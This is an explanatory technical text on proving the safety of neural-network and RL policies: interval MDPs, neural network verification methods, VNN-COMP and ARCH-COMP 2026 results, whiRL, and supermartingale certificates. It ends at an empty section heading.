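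Over endless runs, it makes a large difference whether a transition's probability range includes zero. If a robot that cannot fall leaves its cell with a probability between 0.001 and 0.8 at each step, it will eventually leave with probability 1, whatever the true values are. If the range starts at 0, the robot stays forever in the worst case. Bahmani and colleagues show that the automata used for ordinary MDPs still work when every possible transition has a lower limit above zero. Otherwise the problem becomes a game against the environment and requires a stricter kind of automaton.

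### Continuous states

The height and speed of a bouncing ball can take infinitely many values, so no program can query the policy in every state. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, group the states into finitely many regions and build an interval MDP over them. They study networks that choose at random among a few actions, in environments whose rules are known and deterministic.

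The method starts from a region that contains all initial states. Each region is a polyhedron whose sides face a fixed set of directions. In two dimensions, the simplest choices are rectangles and octagons.

It then bounds the policy's action probabilities over the region. An optimiser finds the highest and lowest scores the network can give each action in the region. The upper limit on an action's probability uses that action's highest score and the other actions' lowest scores, and the lower limit uses the reverse. Suppose there are two actions, A with scores from 1 to 2 and B with scores from 0 to 1. The probability of A is then at most e²/(e² + e⁰) = 0.88 and at least e¹/(e¹ + e¹) = 0.50. The true range may be narrower, because A's highest score and B's lowest may occur in different states.

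If the range is wider than a chosen threshold, the method splits the region. It samples 1,000 states, looks up the policy's probabilities there, and picks the direction and position of the cut that best separate states with high probabilities from those with low ones. Samples can show that a region needs splitting, but they can miss extreme values, so the optimiser has to confirm that a range is narrow enough.

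For each resulting piece and each action, the method computes a new region that contains every possible next state. Repeating this for k steps gives the interval MDP. The interval MDP doesn't track which piece of a region contains the real state, so the solver computes the worst case over both the pieces and the probabilities. Bacci and Parker prove that, for every state in the initial region, the result is an upper bound on the true probability of failure within k steps.

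They tested networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. For the ball, failure means that it stops bouncing. With a wide range of starting heights and speeds, a limit of 20 steps and the same splitting threshold, the bounds were:

| Regions | Merging | Abstract states | Bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | Yes | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 |
| Octagons | Yes | 6,273 | 0 | 33 |
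| Rectangles | No | 23,337 | 0.006 | 91 |
| Octagons | No | 16,837 | 0 | 111 |

"Merging" means reusing an earlier region when a new one lies entirely inside it. This saves time, but the earlier region may include states that the ball would never reach from the new one. The analysis with octagons proves that the ball cannot stop bouncing within 20 steps, so the bound of 0.63 comes entirely from the abstraction.

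In a test with two cars, the policy controls the rear car's acceleration and must not let it overtake the one in front. The bounds for seven steps ranged from 0.031 to 0.62, depending on the shape of the regions, the threshold and merging. In most configurations, polyhedra with directions chosen to suit the policy gave worse bounds than octagons. For a pendulum balanced upright, the bound over six steps was 0.057 and took more than an hour to compute. The method typically couldn't handle longer horizons within three hours, and a car on a long journey makes far more than seven decisions.

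When such a bound is high, the policy may be dangerous or the regions may be too coarse. Using smaller regions can help to tell which, but it takes more computation. A low bound is reliable, because every approximation in the method errs towards overestimating the risk.

An ordinary discrete model has no such protection. The sepsis model treats all patients in a cluster as identical, so its survival probability may be too high or too low for real patients. Manganaris and colleagues consider it unrealistic in most cases to assume that a discrete model can represent the environment faithfully. For a robot in a building, an exact probability from Storm may therefore be less informative than a loose upper bound that covers every position the robot can occupy.

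## Proving what a neural network policy does over a region of states

Bacci and Parker's method for continuous states depends on an optimiser that finds the highest and lowest scores a network can give each action over a whole region. The optimiser can't run the network on every state, so it works from the network's weights instead. Analysing networks this way is now its own field, called neural network verification. Most of its tools check one decision at a time, and a few extend the results to whole runs.

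### One decision, every state in the region

Recall the robot with a laser range finder that must not go forward when an obstacle is straight ahead. Let X be the set of all readings within 2 cm of the nominal ones. If the robot takes the action with the highest score, the verifier has to answer this question:

*Is there an input x in X for which "forward" scores at least as high as every other action?*

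*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) gives the general form of the query as a network, a condition P on its inputs and a condition Q on its outputs. Q usually describes the opposite of what the owner wants. The verifier returns "SAT" (satisfiable), with an input that meets both conditions, or "UNSAT" (unsatisfiable), which proves the property the owner wants. If the verifier returns an input, the owner can run the network on it to see the error.

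Most verifiers accept only linear conditions, possibly joined by "and" and "or". Bollig notes that linear arithmetic over the real numbers covers many of the properties people care about. Requiring a particular action takes more work to verify than prohibiting one. If the robot must brake everywhere in X, the verifier has to show that no input in X makes "forward" score higher than "brake", then do the same for "left" and every other action.

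A network with two neurons is enough to compare the main methods. It computes

*y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),*

which is the absolute value of x. For x between −1 and 1, its output ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose the owner wants a proof that y never exceeds 1.5 on this region, so the verifier searches for an x with y > 1.5.

### Exact encodings

A ReLU neuron is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. It is linear in each mode, so once the verifier has fixed the mode of every neuron, an ordinary linear programming solver can settle the question. However, *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that the search grows exponentially because each neuron has two possible modes. The example network has four combinations of modes, while a network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰.

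Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine a logical search over such choices with a procedure for arithmetic. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, adapts this approach to neural networks by extending simplex, a standard method for linear programs. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and, as *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) describes, lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function.

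In the example, let a and b be the outputs of the two neurons. The linear constraints alone allow x = 0 and a = b = 0.8, which gives y = 1.6. But ReLU(0) is 0, so a and b should both be 0. Raising x to 0.8 repairs a, but b must then be 0, and y falls to 0.8. If such repairs keep failing, the solver splits the problem on the sign of x. For x ≥ 0, a is at most 1 and b is 0. For x ≤ 0, a is 0 and b is at most 1. In neither case can y exceed 1.5, so the answer is UNSAT.

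In a larger network, the linear constraints often rule out a violation before the solver has split on most of the neurons. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes Reluplex as sound and complete, and attributes most of the problem's complexity to the activation functions that the algorithm can often ignore.

Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choices with a variable s that must be 0 or 1. If a neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output r must satisfy

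*r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ us and r ≤ z − l(1 − s).*

These constraints force r = z when s = 1 and r = 0 when s = 0. A general-purpose solver can search over the values of s. It first lets s take fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve but allows outputs that the real neuron can't produce. The closer l and u are to the neuron's true limits, the fewer impossible outputs remain, so tools that use this encoding compute tight limits first.

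### Bound propagation, and branch and bound

Bound propagation is faster than exact methods but less precise. It calculates limits on the network's values layer by layer, much as the network calculates the values themselves, and graphics processors can do this for thousands of regions at once.

The simplest version uses interval arithmetic. In the example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so y must lie between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 1.5. The calculation treats the two neurons as independent, even though the first outputs 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1.

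Splitting the region at zero restores the connection. For x between 0 and 1, the first neuron outputs between 0 and 1 and the second outputs 0, so y lies between 0 and 1. The other half gives the same bounds. Combining the two gives the exact range of y, from 0 to 1, which proves that y ≤ 1.5.

Linear bound propagation, the basis of a widely used method called CROWN, keeps more of the connection from the start. It bounds each neuron's output by straight lines instead of constants. If z lies between l and u as before, then

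*ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).*

In the example, this gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two cancels x and gives y ≤ 1 without any split. For the lower bound, ReLU(z) ≥ αz holds for every slope α between 0 and 1. Equal slopes for the two neurons give y ≥ 0, while slopes of 1 and 0 give only y ≥ −1. A refinement of CROWN called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent.

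Even with the best slopes, the limit can be higher than the network's true maximum. For example, ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x) never exceeds 0.5 on the same region, but the best limit from these lines is 0.75. Splitting at zero lowers the limit to 0.5, so it gives the true maximum here too.

Branch and bound turns splitting into a general procedure. The verifier bounds the output over the whole region and stops if the bounds prove the property. Otherwise it looks for a counterexample, splits the region, and repeats these steps on every part it has not yet settled. It can split the range of an input or the mode of a neuron. Splitting inputs works well for a policy with five inputs, since halving each one gives only 32 parts. For an image with thousands of pixels, the verifier usually has to split on neurons. Once it has fixed every neuron's mode, the remaining problem is linear, so an exact solver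 can solve it. The number of parts can still be enormous, because the verification problem is NP-complete.

The verifier needs to split only on neurons that can take either mode within the region. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends heavily on the size of the region as well as the size of the network.

### ACAS Xu, from case study to benchmark

The best-known networks in this field come from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of the 45 networks takes five numbers that describe an encounter with another aircraft and scores five pieces of turning advice, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters.

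*Reluplex* used these networks as its main test and could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier techniques could. The researchers wrote ten properties, each about the advice given in some region of encounters. Verifiers now usually check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, making 186 problems in total. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

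In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. PyRAT, one of the three, took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each of the first 42 problems. Part of the improvement comes from running PyRAT on a graphics processor, but the improvement is still large. ACAS Xu is now a routine test for new verifiers.

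### VNN-COMP 2026

The competition compares verifiers on rented computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for running out of time, and −150 points for an incorrect result. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. With 24 benchmarks in the regular track, the highest possible score is 2,400. These are the top five of the 13 listed tools:

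| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the 3,373 problems. It combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, and adds mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. It also came first a year earlier, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). Vibecheck, a new tool, came within 3% of the winner's score. A team at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

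The networks range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, but size is a poor guide to difficulty:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

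Despite the VGGNet16 result, the table doesn't show that a policy with 138 million parameters can be verified over regions as broad as those in ACAS Xu. Some of the 18 VGGNet16 properties let only a single pixel change. Such a change probably moves most neurons' inputs only slightly, so few neurons can switch modes and the verifier has few cases to split. Other VGGNet16 properties let every pixel change. The transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks, by contrast, were deliberately filtered to remove problems that basic bound propagation could solve.

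The column of proved properties also deserves some caution, because a tool can report a proof without supplying it. The organisers accept the result unless another tool finds a counterexample. Tools must supply any counterexample they report, and the organisers run the network to check it.

SobolBox, which came twelfth, openly takes advantage of this. It samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs near the most promising ones, and can report a property as proved if it finds no output that violates the property. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound", but they still earned full marks on two benchmarks.

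Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This may be a real advance, but a false proof could easily go unnoticed because the transformer benchmark leaves out problems with easily found counterexamples. The organisers marked ten of ACT's results on other benchmarks as incorrect.

The SoundnessBench benchmark tests for this problem with built-in counterexamples that the usual gradient-based search is unlikely to find. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses this search, found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45. The organisers want to require checkable proofs eventually, which would probably help someone who plans to rely on a verified policy more than another gain in speed.

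### Why safe decisions can add up to an unsafe run

Suppose a verifier has proved that the robot never goes forward when an obstacle is within 20 cm. If one forward step covers 30 cm, the robot can still hit a wall 25 cm away without violating the specification, which doesn't account for how far the robot moves. Specifications for single decisions also tend to cover only situations where the right action is obvious, and a run may pass through many others.

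*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) describes an attempt to prove the ACAS Xu networks safe in a closed loop with two moving aircraft. The researchers rounded the states to a grid, so that the system behaved like a large lookup table, and worked backwards from collisions to the states that could lead to them. This method works for networks of any size and could in principle have verified the system for all valid starting states and speeds. Instead, the researchers found many near mid-air collisions, which also occur without the rounding, even with perfect sensors and ideal manoeuvres.

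### Propagating sets through controller and plant

Most closed-loop verifiers work forwards. They use a model of the "plant", the engineers' term for the physical system under control, and repeat four steps:

1. Start with a set that contains every possible current state.
2. Bound the network's outputs over that set.
3. Compute a set that contains every state the plant can reach under those outputs before the network's next decision.
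4. Check this set against the specification, and use its final part as the next starting set.

If the sets contain no unsafe state, no run from the initial set reaches one within the time limit. If a set does contain one, the cause may be the approximation rather than the policy, as with Bacci and Parker's bounds.

The excess can grow quickly. Suppose the state is a single number x, the controller outputs u = −x/2, and the next state is x + u. Each step halves the state, so a run that starts between −1 and 1 is within about 0.001 of zero after ten steps. A verifier that uses only intervals puts u between −0.5 and 0.5, so it puts x + u between −1.5 and 1.5. The upper bound combines the largest x with the largest u, a pair the controller never produces. The interval grows by half at every step and runs from about −58 to 58 after ten steps, so the verifier cannot show that the system is stable.

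Practical tools therefore describe each set in a way that records how the output depends on the state. One option is a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an error interval. In the example, such a description would keep the relation u = −x/2 and so account for the cancellation. For a real network and a curved trajectory, some error remains at every step, and the plant may amplify it. The verifier can split the initial set into small boxes and analyze each one separately, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions it splits.

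### ARCH-COMP 2026

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a friendly competition for this harder problem. Four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) worked on 12 benchmarks, although not every tool tried every one. The controllers have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Most tasks last between one and twenty seconds and involve 10 to 50 decisions. Some of the results were:

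| Task | Time covered | Decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 5 s | 50 | Proved by all four tools |
| Quadrotor reaches and holds a height | 5 s | 50 | Proved by CORA (33 s) and CROWN-Reach (58 min) |
| Aeroplane stays within limits | 2 s | 20 | Counterexample found |
| Spacecraft docking within a speed limit | 40 s | 40 | Open |
| Cart balances a pole | 10 s | 500 | Proved only for a smaller initial set |

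For the cart, CORA succeeded with the initial set shrunk to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3% of its volume. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the very frequent decisions cause the difficulty, since the network and the plant interact 500 times and the excess can build up each time.

Simulations of the spacecraft looked stable, but CORA's computed set "explodes over time". JuliaReach produced a proof only after the range of starting velocities was halved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification's speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on distance. The starting speeds are also close to that limit. At the nearest starting position, the highest starting speed is about 0.396 and the limit is about 0.403, so a computed set that is 2% too large fails.

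CROWN-Reach had to split the initial set into 1,024 boxes to verify the quadrotor task. The range of outcomes has hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach has become several times faster on some tasks.

Training can make a controller easier to verify. In a navigation task, one controller was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and another was trained on sets of possible states instead of single states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. But robust training can reduce accuracy. The VNN-COMP networks include image classifiers trained to withstand small changes to every pixel. One type classified 83.5% of test images correctly when trained for changes of 2/255 of the brightness range, and 57.2% when trained for 8/255.

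A counterexample doesn't always point to a bad policy. The VerticalCAS benchmark uses nine small networks that give a pilot climb or descent advice once a second. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder and is sinking towards it. For the next ten seconds, the vertical distance must stay above 100 feet. CORA and CROWN-Reach tested four rates of descent:

| Initial descent (feet per second) | Pilot accelerates moderately | Pilot accelerates in the worst permitted way |
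|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

In the middle case, the same advice is safe or unsafe depending on how the pilot carries it out, so the result depends heavily on the environment model. The two fastest descents reveal little about the networks, because no policy could have met the specification from those starting states. The model limits upward acceleration to a third of the acceleration of gravity. Even if an aircraft accelerates upward at that rate from the start, one that begins 129 feet above the intruder and sinking at 28.5 feet per second will be only about 93 feet above it after two seconds. If it begins sinking at 25.5 feet per second, it will be 99.5 feet above, just short of the limit.

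The result also depends on when the controller can change its action. In the benchmarks, a controller picks an action and holds it until its next decision, whereas immrax models a controller that adjusts continuously. For a swinging pendulum, the other three tools proved that the controller reaches its target in time, but immrax found a run that fails. Both results are correct because they concern different closed loops.

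### whiRL: policies for computer systems

The ARCH-COMP tools need differential equations for the plant. Nobody has such equations for the internet, where a policy that sets a computer's sending rate faces unpredictable traffic from other computers. Eliyahu and colleagues built whiRL, a tool for such policies. They noticed that learned policies for computer systems often use small neural networks, because experts have already condensed the raw data into a few meaningful inputs.

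To check k decisions in a row, whiRL makes k copies of the network and joins them into one large network. Extra constraints link the inputs of each copy to the inputs and output of the previous one. For example, the congestion controller Aurora takes as input the ten latest measurements of each of three traffic statistics. At the next decision, nine of the ten must be the same as before, shifted by one place, and the newest can take any value the constraints allow. An ordinary verifier for single decisions can then check the combined network.

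If the constraints allow behavior that the real environment does not, a proof remains valid but a counterexample may be impossible in practice. A proof covers only k decisions. In the worst case, the computation needed grows exponentially with the total number of neurons, so each extra copy of the network can add a lot of computation.

Some of the properties concern single bad decisions, and others concern bad behaviour that persists. For the second kind, whiRL can search for a loop, a sequence of states that returns to its starting point without the desired action occurring. If whiRL finds one, the policy could repeat it forever.

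Eliyahu and colleagues examined three policies:

- **Aurora** could keep lowering its sending rate under excellent network conditions until it reached the minimum, and then stay there. It could also hold its rate steady despite heavy packet loss. One property did hold for up to eight decisions: under constant heavy loss, Aurora doesn't go on forever without reducing its rate. The check took seconds for three decisions and hours for eight, and for nine it hit the 24-hour limit.
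- **Pensieve** picks the resolution for each four-second piece of a video. Even with a fast connection and a well-filled buffer, it could download every piece after the first at the lowest resolution. whiRL found such cases for videos of up to 36 seconds. In the opposite situation, with a poor connection, it found no case in which Pensieve kept choosing higher resolutions.
- **DeepRM** assigns jobs to computers in a cluster. It could try to start a job when the processors and memory were already full.

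The original systems may not have these faults. For Aurora, the researchers replaced an activation function that their verifier didn't support and retrained the network. They also made Pensieve and DeepRM deterministic, although the originals choose at random. Some of the systems also have manual rules that override the network when it makes an obvious mistake. Still, the results show that a policy can earn good rewards in training and fail requirements its designers would take for granted.

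More training didn't make Aurora satisfy more properties. The researchers checked it after each of seven training episodes, and the properties that held at the end already held after the first episode, while the others never held. They attribute this to the reward function. Pensieve, for instance, loses a lot of reward when a video stalls, which may be why it learned to avoid high resolutions on a bad connection but not to use them on a good one.

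Eliyahu and colleagues suggest extending the proof beyond a fixed number of decisions by looking for an invariant, a condition that holds in every initial state and that no transition can break. If no bad state satisfies the condition, the policy is safe for runs of any length, and the verifier has to check only one transition at a time.

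## Lyapunov, barrier and supermartingale certificates

A certificate function assigns each state a number, whereas an invariant only separates states that satisfy a condition from those that don't. The numbers can therefore measure progress towards a goal as well as safety. If they satisfy certain inequalities across every step, a property is proved for runs of any length, including infinite ones. The proof doesn't require computing which states the system can reach after many steps, so approximation errors don't build up over time as they do in set-based verifiers.

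### Systems without chance

In the earlier closed-loop example, the state was a single number x and the controller halved it at every step. A verifier that used only intervals could not show that this system is stable, but stability can be shown with the function V(x) = |x|. Each step halves V from any state, so a run that starts between −1 and 1 stays there and approaches zero.

This V is a Lyapunov function, meaning that it is zero at the target, is positive everywhere else, and falls at every step until the system reaches the target. The energy of a swinging pendulum is a familiar example, because friction reduces it until the pendulum hangs still. A barrier function proves only safety. It is at most 0 in every initial state and above 0 in every unsafe state, and no step raises it from at most 0 to above 0. For the halving system, |x| − 1 is a barrier function, and it proves that x never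 leaves the range from −1 to 1.

Engineers used to design such functions by hand or, for systems with polynomial equations, compute them by convex optimisation. Neither kind of function works for the corridor robot, because every step carries some risk of a fall. A function cannot decrease at every step of every run if some runs end in a fall, so the conditions have to hold on average instead.

### The reach-avoid conditions

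Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, define a certificate for the claim that, with probability at least p, a run reaches a target set without entering an unsafe set on the way. The certificate is a function V that is never negative and satisfies three conditions:

1. *Initial condition: V ≤ 1 in every initial state.*
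2. *Safety condition: V ≥ 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.*
3. *Expected decrease: for some fixed ε > 0, in every state outside the target with V below 1/(1 − p), the average of V after one step is at most V − ε.*

For p = 0.9, V must rise at least tenfold before the run can enter an unsafe state, although V falls on average at every step.

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose average next value never exceeds its present value. A gambler's money is a supermartingale in a casino where no game favours the player. If the gambler starts with one dollar and cannot borrow, the chance of ever having ten dollars is at most one in ten, whatever the betting strategy.

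The proof for V uses the same idea. Follow V along a run and call the tracked value X. If the run reaches the target, set X to 0 and keep it there. If V reaches λ = 1/(1 − p) first, freeze X at λ. The average of X never rises, so after n steps it is at most the starting value X₀. The runs that have reached λ by then contribute λ each to this average, and the others contribute at least 0. Therefore

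*λ × P(X reaches λ within n steps) ≤ average of X after n steps ≤ X₀.*

This holds for every n, so the probability that X ever reaches λ is at most X₀/λ, which is at most 1 − p because X₀ is at most 1. Every unsafe state has a value of at least λ, so the probability of entering one before the target is also at most 1 − p.

The expected decrease also prevents a run from continuing forever without reaching the target or λ. Each step before the freeze lowers the average value by at least ε, and the average can't fall below zero, so the expected number of steps before the freeze is at most V/ε, where V is the value in the initial state. A run therefore reaches the target or λ with probability 1, and it reaches the target first with probability at least p.

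As Žikelić and colleagues note, if the target set is empty and ε is 0, the conditions become those of a stochastic barrier function. Such a function bounds the chance of ever entering an unsafe state but cannot prove that the system will reach a target.

### A certificate for the robot

For the policy that goes slow in the first cell and fast in the second, let h be the probability that the run ends in a fall and T the expected number of steps left until the run ends:

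| State | h | T | W = h + 0.001T |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cell | 0.061875 | 2.2375 | 0.0641125 |
| Second cell | 0.05 | 1 | 0.051 |
| Goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fallen | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The failure probability in each state equals its average one step later:

*0.20 × 0.061875 + 0.79 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.061875,*

*0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05.*

The supermartingale inequality with λ = 1 therefore bounds the chance of a fall from the first cell by 0.061875, which is also the exact probability. Finding these numbers required solving the equations, but checking them takes only a few multiplications.

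The function h doesn't prove that the robot reaches the goal, because the average of h stays the same instead of falling. A robot that stood still in the first cell forever would have a failure probability of 0 there, which also satisfies the one-step equation, but it would never reach the goal.

T, the expected number of remaining steps, supplies the missing decrease because it falls by exactly 1 per step on average. W therefore also falls on average, by exactly 0.001 per step, and proves that the robot falls with probability at most 0.0641125 and arrives with probability at least 0.9359. The true probability of arrival is 0.9381. Dividing W by 0.0641125 gives a function with a value of 1 in the first cell and about 15.6 in the fallen state, as the published conditions require. Using a smaller multiple of T in W would bring the bound closer to the true value.

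*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) describes a rule that avoids the loss entirely by using two functions. One bounds the chance of leaving a safe region, and the other proves that a run that never leaves the region must arrive. For the robot, h and T can serve as these two functions, and the bound is then exactly 0.938125.

### Learning a certificate and checking it

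Nobody can tabulate h for a neural network policy with continuous states. Žikelić and colleagues instead train a second network to represent V, in a loop between a learner and a verifier:

1. The learner trains V to satisfy the conditions at a finite set of states, with a penalty for each violation. It estimates the average next value of V from random samples.
2. The verifier divides the state space into small cells and checks the conditions over every cell.
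3. If a check fails, the verifier returns the states where it failed. The learner adds them to its training set and trains again, and the verifier refines the grid.
4. The loop ends when every check succeeds or time runs out.

The learner can also adjust the policy during this loop. The guarantee does not depend on training quality, because the verifier must confirm that V is a certificate.

Bound propagation is enough to check the initial and safety conditions over each cell. The expected decrease is harder because it involves V, the policy, the environment and the noise together. The verifier checks it only at the grid points, but with a safety margin. The margin uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If L_V, L_f and L_π are the constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the policy, and every state lies within a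 distance τ of a grid point, the average of V has to fall at each grid point by more than

*τ × L_V × (L_f × (L_π + 1) + 1).*

Moving from a grid point to a nearby state changes V by at most τL_V and the average next value by at most τL_V L_f(L_π + 1). If the average decrease in V at the grid point is larger than the sum of these two bounds, V also decreases on average at the nearby state. With L_V = 2, L_f = 1, L_π = 4 and τ = 0.001, for example, the decrease at the grid point must exceed 0.012. *VeRecycle* (2025), a method for reusing certificates after the environment changes, also relies on checks over cells.

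The number of grid points limits the method to small state spaces. With 100 points along each dimension, a two-dimensional grid has 10,000 points and a six-dimensional one has a trillion. The learner also penalises large Lipschitz constants, because smoother networks allow a coarser grid.

### What the experiments certified

The tests used a policy network and a certificate network, each with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, and a time limit of three hours. The comparison method trained a certificate for arrival alone and then worked out what bound on safety it happened to imply. The highest certified probabilities of reaching the target safely were:

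| Task | Arrival and safety together | Arrival first, then safety |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional linear system | 93.3% | 83.4% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% |
| Avoiding two obstacles | 90.4% | No certificate |

The linear system and the pendulum each have only two state dimensions. The linear task is also easier than the 93.3% suggests. Every initial state is within 0.05 of the target, in a space 3 units wide, and noise moves each coordinate by at most 0.01 per step. The nearest unsafe states are more than one unit away. A reasonable policy should fail far less often than 6.7% of the time, so the certified 93.3% is probably a loose bound.

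Proving a higher probability requires a steeper certificate V. To prove 99.9%, V has to rise a thousandfold between the initial and the unsafe states, which makes its Lipschitz constant L_V large and the required grid very fine. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) uses a logarithmic scale, where a thousandfold rise is an increase of only about 6.9.

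In a second experiment, the policies received a fifth of the usual initial training. With the policy fixed, the loop found no certificate for any of the three tasks. When it could also adjust the policy, it certified 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for the obstacle task but still failed on the pendulum.

The failures with a fixed policy don't prove that those policies were unsafe, since the search may have missed a certificate. The successes apply only to the adjusted policies, so an owner who has already tested a policy extensively would have to repeat the tests after such an adjustment.

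Adjusting the policy may still be more practical. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains the controller and the certificate together for continuous-time systems, so that violations of the certificate's conditions guide changes to the controller. It describes the alternative as repeatedly retraining a controller and trying to certify it again without knowing what to improve.

### Proofs over a whole state space in VNN-COMP 2026

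When the policy and the environment are deterministic, an ordinary neural network verifier can check a certificate once the certificate, the policy and the environment's dynamics are combined into a single network. The cersyve benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 does this for a set of standard control tasks. In each problem, the verifier must prove that every state the certificate marks as safe meets the safety constraints, and that no step leads out of the marked set.

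Ladner and colleagues explain that the cersyve properties have to hold for all states within fixed limits. Most of the competition's other benchmarks cover a small neighbourhood of a data point or one part of the input space. The cersyve systems have two to six state dimensions, and the combined networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters. The benchmark has only 12 problems, with a total time limit of under half an hour. A few thousand parameters is therefore a better guide to the scale at which verifiers are now tested on whole state spaces than the size of the competition's largest image classifier.

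Another benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, tests Lyapunov functions for a simulated quadrotor with six state dimensions, using a network of 275 parameters. Its proofs cover only states where the Lyapunov function lies within given limits. The benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small network trained to approximate them, to keep the problem simple for verifiers. A proof therefore applies to the approximation, and extending it to a real quadrotor would require a separate bound on the approximation error.

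### Value functions as certificates

Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn a value function, which gives the policy's expected return from each state. With a reward of 1 for arrival and no discounting, the robot's value is 0.938125 in the first cell and 0.95 in the second. Subtracting these values from 1 gives the failure probabilities h, so the value function already contains a safety certificate, but it lacks the strict decrease needed to prove arrival.

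*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that discounting can supply the decrease that a certificate requires for properties that hold with probability 1. The paper considers omega-regular properties, a broad class of requirements on infinite runs that includes everything linear temporal logic can express. Each such property combines requirements of the form "if a run visits a set A infinitely often, it also visits a set B infinitely often".

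In their first design, the agent earns a reward of 1 at every step in B, and also in any region from which the run will never visit A or B again. The certificate is

*W = 1/(1 − γ) − V,*

where V is now the value function and γ is the discount factor. No return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so W is never negative. As a run gets closer to the reward, discounting reduces the reward less, so V rises on average and W falls.

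For the robot, this can prove that every run ends, with probability 1, at the goal or in a fall. If B contains both end states and γ is 0.9, the value is 10 in those states, 9 in the second cell and about 7.91 in the first, which gives W = 0, 1 and 2.09. From the first cell, the average next W is 0.20 × 2.09 + 0.79 × 1, or about 1.21, so W falls as required. If only the goal earned a reward, W would stay at 10 in the fallen state and the check would fail. That result would be correct, because the robot does not always reach the goal.

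The first design requires knowing which regions the policy never leaves, while a second needs only the specification. The second design rewards visits to B, penalises visits to the part of A outside B, and applies discounting only at those states.

Abate and colleagues tested their theorems on a slippery 20-by-20 grid with eight specifications. For each specification, they compared a policy that satisfies it with probability 1 with a policy that doesn't. The certificates passed every check for the policies that satisfy their specifications and failed for the others, and the model checker PRISM confirmed the results.

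These tests used exact value functions, which are available only for small finite models. The theorems also cover continuous states, but there a network would have to approximate V, and small errors can make the check fail. Suppose a run will reach its goal in exactly 1,000 steps and then stay there, and γ is 0.999. W is about 632 and falls by only about 0.37 at the next step, so an error of 0.1% can be larger than the decrease.

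The theorems assume that the policy satisfies the property and, in the first design, that the expected time to reach the reward is bounded. The owner doesn't have to verify these assumptions, because any W that passes the check is a valid certificate, however it was found. But the check requires a set of states that contains every initial state and that the run never leaves. Finding such a set is a separate problem.

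### When a certificate must exist

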